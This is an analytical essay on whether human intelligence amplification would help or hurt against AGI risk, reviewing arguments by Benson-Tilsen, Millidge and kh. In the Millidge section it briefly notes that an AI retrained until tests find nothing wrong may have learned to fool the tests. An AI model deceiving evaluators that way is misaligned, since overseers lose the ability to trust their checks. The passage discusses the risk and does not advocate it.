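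Benson-Tilsen divides capabilities research along a rough spectrum from "Red" to "Blue". Red research takes ideas that already work and scales them up in large training runs. It attracts money and attention, and at any given time it is the most likely to set off an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself. Blue research looks for fundamentally new ideas and contributes more to reaching AGI in the long run.

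Red research is easier to regulate because it needs big data centres, and governments can detect their chips, power supply and heat. Researchers can do Blue research on ordinary computers and in conversation, so regulators would struggle even to define it. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen hopes that a ban could stop Red research but thinks it probably could not stop Blue research.

Amplification would probably speed up Blue research most, since a shortage of difficult ideas holds it back. Very intelligent people may also enjoy this sort of solitary, technical puzzle. Progress could jump further if small, isolated groups became able to combine their work, and Blue research has far more such groups than alignment does.

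Red research depends less on new ideas, but it has the money to recruit enhanced people. Its leaders might also hurry to finish AGI before enhanced people could replace or stop them, and a government might hurry too if a rival state kept amplification to itself. Either rush could begin before any enhanced child had grown up.

### Why regulation and alignment might gain less

Regulating AGI takes a lot of work that isn't especially difficult intellectually. Campaigners already know how to explain the danger, but they have to reach many people, who then need time to absorb the message. Policymakers need time to negotiate and have other concerns. Most people alive today would never receive much amplification, so they would not do any of this faster. Benson-Tilsen also suspects that there is a soft threshold past which researchers could escape regulators, as happens with tax evasion and media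 piracy. If so, a modest advantage for the researchers could have a large effect.

However, Benson-Tilsen thinks regulation needs more than effort. In part 1, he lists persuading nearly everyone not to build AGI for 100 years among the things nobody yet knows how to do. Keeping a ban in force for a century could well require new ideas, though campaigning for a first ban may take mostly patience.

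In part 2 he gives four reasons to think that alignment would make less use of added intelligence than capabilities research would:

- **Feedback.** Capabilities researchers can see what current systems do badly, try something and measure the result. Most of the important alignment problems appear only in actual AGI, so experiments on current systems tell researchers little about them.
- **Accumulation.** A new training method can work with many existing designs and datasets, and so leads to further ideas. Progress in alignment often means discovering another constraint on possible solutions, and constraints don't combine as productively.
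- **Parallel work.** Many people can pursue separate capabilities projects at once. In alignment, each person must first understand most of the known constraints. Benson-Tilsen compares this to P versus NP, the question of whether every problem with easily checked solutions is also easy to solve. Mathematicians have proved that whole classes of plausible strategy cannot settle it, and anyone who doesn't know those results will probably waste time on one of them.
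- **Other traits.** Alignment depends more on patience, humility and a habit of looking for flaws in one's own ideas, which IQ predicts less well than it predicts technical skill.

The point about feedback seems to conflict with part 1, which gave the lack of feedback as a reason to expect alignment to benefit most from intelligence. Both claims can be true, because when experiments don't help, progress has to come from thinking, but each hour of thinking may also achieve less. The important question is how much faster alignment would go with better thinkers, which neither essay estimates.

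Benson-Tilsen adds that alignment benefits most from extremely intelligent people and gets no special advantage from additional people who are only somewhat intelligent, whereas capabilities research can use both. If he is right, his lower target for amplification is riskier than his original one. A gain of 50 points would mostly produce people like today's gifted people, and they would help capabilities research more than alignment.

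### A race between alignment and AGI

Suppose that, from the day enhanced people start their careers, alignment needs 40 more years of work at the present speed and AGI needs 20. If amplification doubles both speeds, alignment takes 20 years and AGI takes 10. AGI still arrives before alignment is solved, and regulators have ten fewer years in which they might stop it. With these numbers and no ban, alignment is solved first only if amplification speeds it up more than twice as much as capabilities research.

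That could happen if the two fields depend on hard thinking to different degrees. Suppose enhanced people do hard thinking four times as fast and everything else at the usual speed. If alignment work consists entirely of hard thinking, it goes four times as fast. If only half of capabilities work is hard thinking, the other half takes as long as before, and the field as a whole goes 1 ÷ (0.5 + 0.5/4) = 1.6 times as fast. The table shows this case and several others, including some in which a ban on AGI slows capabilities research to a quarter of its former speed.

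| What changes | Years until alignment | Years until AGI | Which comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 40 | 20 | AGI |
| Both speeds double | 20 | 10 | AGI |
| Alignment 4 times as fast, capabilities 1.6 times | 10 | 12.5 | Alignment |
| Ban, no amplification | 40 | 80 | Alignment |
| Ban, both speeds double | 20 | 40 | Alignment |
| Ban, alignment 2 times as fast, capabilities 5 times | 20 | 16 | AGI |

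The 1.6-fold speedup is more plausible for Red research, which depends on large training runs, than for Blue. If Blue research is entirely hard thinking, it also goes four times as fast, and if AGI comes from it, AGI arrives in 5 years, before alignment is ready. Amplification would therefore help alignment most in a race against Red research, which a ban could stop anyway.

Speeding up alignment and capabilities research equally doesn't change which finishes first, but it does shorten the ban that alignment would need to finish first. Suppose governments stop all capabilities research while alignment research continues. Without amplification, the ban must last more than 20 years. If amplification doubles the speed of both, the ban must last only a little more than 10. This is a considerable benefit, because governments are more likely to sustain a ban for 10 years than for 20.

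It also fits Yudkowsky's proposal, in which delaying AGI comes first. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a pause is the top priority. He wrote under *New cause area* that an extra dollar does much more good when spent on a global ban, amplification or both than on alignment research.

The race may be harder for alignment to win than the table suggests. The usual hope is to build an aligned AI powerful enough to end the danger from all other AIs, but this would probably require much of the same capabilities research as building an unaligned AGI. In part 2, Benson-Tilsen gives this as a reason to expect alignment to lose even if amplification speeds up alignment research.

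He has also become less confident that enhanced people would help by solving alignment. He writes in the *FAQ* that alignment is so hard that solving it is "not that helpful of an out". Enhanced people might instead find ways to keep a stronger ban in force, improve society's decisions or develop better amplification. Under *New cause area*, he is unsure whether more of the benefit would come from alignment or from some other solution. If the benefit came mainly from a stronger ban, the important comparison would be between how much greater intelligence helped capabilities research and how much it helped regulation. Part 2 gives several reasons to expect it to help regulation less.

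### Disrupting a system that partly works

Benson-Tilsen answers his own reversal test by arguing that societies have adapted to present conditions. They have some ability to regulate dangerous technology, and a rapid change could disrupt that ability. Countries might quarrel over amplification and neglect AGI, or people without amplification might lose hope of influencing the future. If institutions work best under the conditions they have adapted to, either raising or lowering intelligence could do harm, and the present level could be a local optimum.

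Bostrom and Ord anticipated this type of objection, calling it the argument from transition costs. They reply that the transition to higher intelligence would happen once, while the benefits would be permanent. This is a good answer for school curricula and tax codes, which are among their examples. It is less convincing if AGI could kill everyone during the transition, because nobody would be left to benefit.

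One better reply is that germline amplification would probably spread slowly, giving institutions decades to adjust. Another is that present conditions aren't stable, because AI is already changing them. If AGI kills everyone by default, as Benson-Tilsen assumes, keeping things as they are isn't safe either.

The race also casts doubt on the first line of his three-line proof. If people were less intelligent and both kinds of research went at half speed, alignment would take 80 years and AGI 40. AGI would still come first, but regulators would have 20 more years. If regulation depends less on intelligence than research does, as part 2 suggests, lower intelligence might reduce the risk from AGI. Nobody in the debate proposes this, but the reversal test works only if lower intelligence would not reduce the risk.

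### Would smarter people make better strategic choices?

The strongest objection in the comments under part 2 came from a reader who pointed out how few of the world's most intelligent people work on the risk from AI. Ten years earlier, one could say that they had never thought about AI, but the reader argued that this excuse no longer works. If strategic competence, the ability to see which problems matter and choose a sensible approach, depends little on intelligence, amplification would do little to improve humanity's poor strategy. It could easily make things worse by creating more and harder strategic problems.

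Correcting the commenter's count of people with an IQ above 145 does not weaken the objection much. The lowest estimate in the exchange was 1 million, which assumed a world average IQ of 90, though the commenter thought this estimate looked wrong. In the *FAQ*, Benson-Tilsen implies that about 3,000 people work on AI safety. Even if all of them had an IQ above 145, they would be only 0.3% of that 1 million.

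Benson-Tilsen replied that strategic competence resembles other rare abilities, such as solving deep philosophical problems, organising large groups and understanding people very different from oneself. He guesses that each requires high intelligence together with other, unidentified traits. More intelligence would greatly increase what people with those traits could achieve. It could also partly replace the traits, though inefficiently and only with the right ideas. For example, someone with no natural gift for empathy can still understand others well by being very smart and working very hard at it.

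This reply explains why the most intelligent people alive mostly ignore the problem, and why amplification might still help. But it does not show that good strategists would become a larger share of intelligent people. Suppose 1 person in 1,000 has the other traits, regardless of IQ. On the commenter's original estimate, 11 million people today have an IQ above 145, so about 11,000 of them would have those traits. If amplification produced 80 million more people with an IQ above 145, the number with the traits would rise to about 91,000, but the number without them would rise in the same proportion, from about 11 million to about 91 million. The larger group of strategists could help only if they influenced what the others did, including those who went to work on AGI.

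## Whether enhanced people would have good values, and the proposed safeguards

A commenter on the *Overview* objected that amplification doesn't avoid the hard part of aligning AI, which is that nobody knows how to make a mind far more intelligent while keeping its preferences the same. The commenter thought this applied to human minds too. Value drift is a change in a mind's values caused by altering the mind or the process that forms it.

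Benson-Tilsen thinks the risk of value drift depends on the method. Most methods make limited changes to a normal human brain or to the process by which one normally grows. He considers value drift much more likely with brain emulation, which rebuilds a mind in software. Structures below the cortex play an especially large role in what people value, but their physiology varies more than the cortex's, so modeling them accurately would take much more work. An emulation might therefore reason well before it wanted the same things as the original person. Its builders would also fill gaps in their knowledge by keeping whatever worked, whereas a normal childhood shapes a mind through human contact.

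Germline engineering avoids this problem because the embryo grows the whole brain itself. But this is less reassuring the further engineers move the genome from a normal starting point. A child with a genetic score 10 SD above average could have a combination of variants that nobody has ever had, even if other people carry each variant. Researchers who had measured only IQ wouldn't know how the combination affected compassion or loyalty.

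### Millidge's case that people are harder to align than AI

Beren Millidge, an AI researcher, argued in a November 2025 essay that enhanced people would pose a harder alignment problem than AI. He imagines amplification on an industrial scale, with eggs and sperm grown from stem cells, artificial wombs, and IQs that might reach 300 or more. At roughly $100,000 per person, $1 trillion would pay for 10 million enhanced people every year. Society would soon depend on their decisions, so it would need to be confident that they shared its values.

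Millidge thinks the evidence about human beings is already discouraging. People have selfish drives for power and status, clever sociopaths can plot and deceive, and power tends to corrupt those who get it. He then lists six advantages that AI developers have:

1. They know an AI's learning algorithm and training data. Nobody knows the brain's learning algorithm, and predicting personality from a genome may be as hard as predicting what an AI will learn.
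2. They can read an AI's written reasoning and decode some of its internal signals without its noticing. Brain scans reveal far less, and people know when someone is scanning them.
3. They control everything an AI learns from. Children find their own information, and often conclude the opposite of what authorities teach.
4. They can pause an AI, return it to an earlier state, or run copies of it through different experiments.
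5. They can edit or retrain an AI directly.
6. They can align one AI and copy it exactly. Every enhanced person would be different, and probably so would clones.

Experiments on people would also take about 20 years each and raise serious ethical problems. If a tenth of a cohort turned out to be brilliant sociopaths planning to take over, Millidge asks, would society execute them or imprison them for life?

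He also denies that enhanced people would have special access to human values. In his view, the morals that people most want AI to have are mainly cultural and pass from person to person through language, so language models can learn them too. Values have changed so much over time that most past societies would see today's values as a serious decline, and enhanced people's values could change just as much. Anyone who would accept whatever values enhanced people arrive at as correct has no particular reason to treat an AI's values differently.

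Millidge grants only one advantage, more time, because he expects amplification to take at least 40 to 50 years to have its full effect. But he doubts that better neuroscience would solve the problem first. If scientists understood brains well enough to monitor and edit them, they might also be able to upload minds or build AGI directly.

Millidge's six points show that developers have far more control over AI than anyone has over people. This control matters most if AI starts out with bad or unknown values, and less if most children grow up with acceptable ones. It may also be weaker than it looks. He concedes that developers who keep retraining an AI until their tests find nothing wrong may only have taught it to fool the tests.

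### kh's reply

The LessWrong user kh replied in April 2026 with *Positives of a future with human capability improvement over an AI future*. kh supports a ban on AGI. The post lists only the advantages of improving human capabilities and does not weigh them against the advantages of AI.

kh's first argument is that similar minds have similar values. If values depend fairly smoothly on how a mind is made, and people who grow up in present societies have pretty good values, then somewhat modified people in somewhat modified societies should have pretty good values too. An AGI would differ much more from people, in both its construction and its upbringing.

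kh also expects enhancement to proceed slowly enough for people to think about each step and for governments to legislate. Voters and politicians would have better intuitions about millions of Einsteins than about AI systems. Power would stay dispersed, because enhanced children would grow up in many families and countries instead of under one company's control. People would remain expensive to create and feed, so somebody with an IQ of 100 could probably find useful work for a long time. Biology would also limit the gains, since brains are hard to enlarge and the gene pool contains a finite number of variants that raise intelligence.

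The assumption of smoothness is doubtful, because power can corrupt people without any change to their biology. kh's argument gives a reason to expect enhanced children to start with decent values, but it is less informative about what would happen once they had far more influence than anyone around them.

Much of the disagreement comes from different assumptions. Millidge imagines mass production, in which whoever spent the trillion dollars could choose the genomes and the upbringing, while kh imagines parents having children. Power would be much less dispersed in Millidge's version. kh also distinguishes values that a society reaches by careful reflection from values that simply replace the old ones, but Millidge thinks nobody can objectively tell them apart.

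They also judge success differently. Millidge asks whether enhanced people would protect everyone else's welfare or at least share some agreed idea of goodness. kh values the continuation of humanity in itself, and writes that if enhanced people killed all other humans it would be very bad, but "it would still be a human future".

A commenter under kh's post thought it would be fine if 1% of enhanced people were psychopaths, because the others could deal with them. Suppose each enhanced person and each AI system has a 1% chance of being dangerous. If a company makes 500 copies of one AI system, there is a 1% chance that all of them are dangerous, and otherwise all are safe. Among 500 enhanced people, about five would be dangerous, and the chance of having none is 0.7%. Variety is therefore safer if dangerous people need a majority to do serious harm, but worse if one person can do it alone.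 If Blue research needs only ordinary computers, as Benson-Tilsen believes, a few reckless geniuses might be enough to do serious harm.

*Aligning Superintelligent Humans*, a LessWrong post about enhancement through brain-computer interfaces, gives another reason for optimism. People can observe their own minds and influence how their values change, and the author expects them to get better at this as their intelligence and self-understanding grow. But the author concedes that most people are bad at keeping their values stable, especially just after gaining power.

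One commenter there warned that kindness without a commitment to existing humans could turn into concern for other possible beings at existing people's expense. The commenter wanted candidates with a record of keeping promises that required sacrifice, even when they expected no reward. Such a record might help in choosing adults for enhancement, but embryos don't have one.

### Capability without wisdom

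Enhanced people could be dangerous even if their values did not change. In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen imagines a three-year-old who suddenly gains an adult's strength. The child would probably do little harm if they also gained an adult's self-control, but would be a disaster without it. Amplification aimed at IQ might similarly make humanity more capable without making it wiser.

In *Genomic emancipation*, an essay on the aims of germline engineering, Benson-Tilsen says cleverness is probably easier to enhance than wisdom. He finds it conceivable that many people who are clever but no wiser would make things worse, though he isn't sure what could convince him of this.

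A commenter under part 2 thought the best argument against amplification was that enhanced people might not have good values. Nobody has a test of wisdom comparable to an IQ test, and the commenter thought collecting enough data to select for wisdom would take far too long. Benson-Tilsen wants to look into measuring wisdom, and thinks better ideas in the culture, together with some intelligence, could increase it. He also argues in the thread under kh's post that humanity is short of ideas about how to behave well and cooperate, and that a clever person of average goodness would want to help find them. But if enhanced people have to find these ideas themselves, they will gain their new abilities before they gain the wisdom.

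Part 2 also suggests that the first users may be unusually willing to break norms. As long as amplification is controversial, it will attract people who ignore reasons for caution. A government that defies international pressure over amplification may also defy rules on AGI. Parents who use amplification early may be overconfident or eager to recruit their children to a cause. If society persecutes the children, they may become antisocial. Even if it doesn't, they may think they can handle AGI safely because they are the cleverest people alive.

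Enhanced people might be hard to guide or check. They might not be persuaded by the arguments that convince others that AGI is dangerous, and they might lie or make mistakes that less intelligent people don't notice. A large early cohort could also form a close community whose members shared the same errors and seldom corrected each other. This possibility counts against kh's expectation that power would stay dispersed. It also poses a problem for Benson-Tilsen, who wants many geniuses working in one place.

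### Does intelligence make people seek power?

When someone in kh's thread suggested that more intelligence might mean more power-seeking, Benson-Tilsen guessed that it meant slightly less on average. He said he had never heard a scientific or statistical case for the suggestion.

Experiments on cooperation give his guess some indirect support. Many use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by cheating, but both do better if both cooperate than if both cheat. Garett Jones's *Are Smarter Groups More Cooperative?* (2008) combined the results of repeated games played at American universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5% to 8% more often for each 100-point increase in their university's average score on the SAT, an admissions test.

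Universities differ in many other ways, so Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019) ran a more controlled test in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*. They split participants into higher- and lower-scoring groups based on a reasoning test and had the members of each group play each other repeatedly. When each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, the higher-scoring groups came to cooperate much more than the lower-scoring ones. When the chance was 50%, which made cooperation less profitable, the difference largely disappeared.

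These players seem to have cooperated because it earned them more money, which is different from having good values. They also faced opponents of similar ability who could punish cheating, whereas an enhanced person might have little to fear from ordinary people. The games measured cooperation for small sums and did not test the desire for power. Students at the most selective universities average perhaps 2 SD above the population mean, so the results provide almost no evidence about people at 7 SD.

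### Limits on what parents may choose

Benson-Tilsen's simplest safeguard is to stop enhancement at 7 SD. This limits how unfamiliar enhanced minds could become, but probably nobody alive is at that level. In *The principle of genomic liberty*, his proposal for laws on genetic choices, he says governments could ban traits far outside the human range as unsafe. His later aim of an expected IQ of about 175 fits that rule better than his original target does.

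He also suggests giving children genes that favour exceptional health and sanity. This might spare them illnesses such as schizophrenia, but a sane person can still be ruthless. Selecting against ruthlessness would mean selecting for personality traits, which he approaches more cautiously. Scientists understand personality poorly and find it hard to measure, parents may misjudge what an extreme trait is like, and a state may want obedient citizens. He probably favours small changes within the normal range, but worries about interfering with values that nobody fully understands.

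Under his proposed rules, a government could stop parents from choosing a child with one-in-a-billion disagreeableness and one-in-600 unconscientiousness, because of the risk of extreme psychopathy. Parents could still choose levels of one in 40 and one in 6, respectively, which he thinks might be more common among creative geniuses. However, his caution about personality may contribute to the imbalance he warns about in part 2, if parents raise IQ and leave character alone.

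One commenter under *Genomic emancipation* wanted to ban all research into the genetics of personality. The commenter argued that greater ability helps a child pursue almost any goal, whereas parents who choose a child's values prevent other possible people from existing. Benson-Tilsen agreed that parents should not micromanage preferences such as whether a child likes mathematics. After talking with the commenter, he said he would think more about banning research into traits that an oppressive regime could force on its people.

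Benson-Tilsen would leave most genetic choices to parents, because he thinks they usually care more about the child than a state or a committee would. As a check on parents, they would eventually have to tell their children what they chose, and if many children with some trait said it had harmed them, society could limit parents' freedom to choose it. The law could also forbid choosing traits that would leave a child unable to complain, such as extreme obedience.

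This would work better for suffering than for bad values, because a person without compassion may be content and would judge the parents' choice by the values that choice had produced.

### Consent

An embryo cannot consent to its parents' genetic choices. Benson-Tilsen replies that nobody chooses their own genome, and that without parental choice the outcome depends on chance, and some children get terrible diseases. Parents already make decisions for two-year-olds, who cannot judge what is good for them.

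The philosopher Jürgen Habermas objected that a person can later reinterpret their upbringing and take responsibility for it, but cannot do the same with genes that their parents chose. Benson-Tilsen answers that engineered people would have a say in the choices made for the next generation. This gives them some influence over other children's genes, but doesn't undo the choice their parents made for them.

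The objection is more serious if parents have a child in order to solve alignment. In *Genomic emancipation*, Benson-Tilsen says parents must choose out of care for the child and should not treat the child as a product. He also wants enhanced people to be free to ignore alignment. But parents who hoped for an alignment researcher might pressure the child, and one of the dangers listed in part 2 is that parents will enlist their children in causes.

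### Access, price and inequality

Benson-Tilsen favours open access partly because he thinks selecting recipients would cause justified conflict. Open access prevents a small group from deciding who deserves enhancement, but it also means reckless people and their children would get it.

A newcomer to the subject reacted to the *Overview* with terror, expecting that only a small fraction of the world would have access and that the gap between rich and poor would widen. Benson-Tilsen agrees that a division into two classes would probably be quite bad, but thinks it unlikely within a few generations. He expects a continuum instead, because use would spread slowly, the technology would improve gradually, and parents would want different amounts of it. He also says geneticists can currently use only about 20% of the causes of variation in IQ, so enhanced children would still differ widely, but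 he admits that this argument needs numbers to have much force.

The table assumes that all enhanced children have the same genetic score, which removes 20% of the usual variance, and that everyone else follows the standard curve.

| Average gain | Chance that a random unenhanced person has a higher IQ than a random enhanced one |
|---|---|
| 10 IQ points | 31% |
| 30 IQ points | 7% |
| 50 IQ points | 0.6% |

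The enhanced and unenhanced groups overlap a great deal with a 10-point gain, but hardly at all with a 50-point gain. So if strong amplification worked, natural variation would not prevent two classes from forming. There would be a continuum only if many parents chose intermediate gains and poor families could afford them.

Benson-Tilsen guesses that a strongly enhanced embryo could eventually cost $5,000 to $25,000, similar to the $8,000 to $20,000 he gives for IVF today. This is far below his earlier figure of $100,000 for iterated meiotic selection, so it depends on the technology becoming much cheaper. Even $5,000 is more than many people in the world earn in a year.

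To widen access, Benson-Tilsen wants governments to fund open research, prevent monopolies and probably offer subsidies. He would let parents spend a voucher on whatever genetic choices they liked, because he thinks a state that paid only for approved choices would come close to eugenics. He opposes nationalising the industry because he doubts governments and charities would build enough clinics.

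An opinion column in The Manila Times (2026) takes nearly the opposite view, calling for testing stricter than American drug approval, a ban on private sales, and access for everyone to any intervention that proves beneficial. This would do more for equality than vouchers, at least within one country, but officials would have to decide which traits counted as beneficial. Vouchers would not give officials that power, but wealthy parents could add their own money and buy more.

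### Upbringing and gradual introduction

Benson-Tilsen also wants to encourage good parenting, peers and honest public debate. These need no new biology and could help develop the traits that IQ leaves out. But parents and teachers have no experience of children whose IQ is 5 or 7 SD above the mean, and part 2 warns that society may be bad at giving them empathy and suitable companions.

Benson-Tilsen argues in *Genomic emancipation* that society should start using weak versions of the technology soon. If it waits while scientific knowledge accumulates, a sudden change may follow, led by people rich or reckless enough to get around the rules. Starting early would let problems appear while they are still small. However, it takes about 20 years to see what a child's character will be in adulthood. If weak enhancement began in 2030 and strong enhancement in 2040, the oldest enhanced children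 would be about ten when strong enhancement began.
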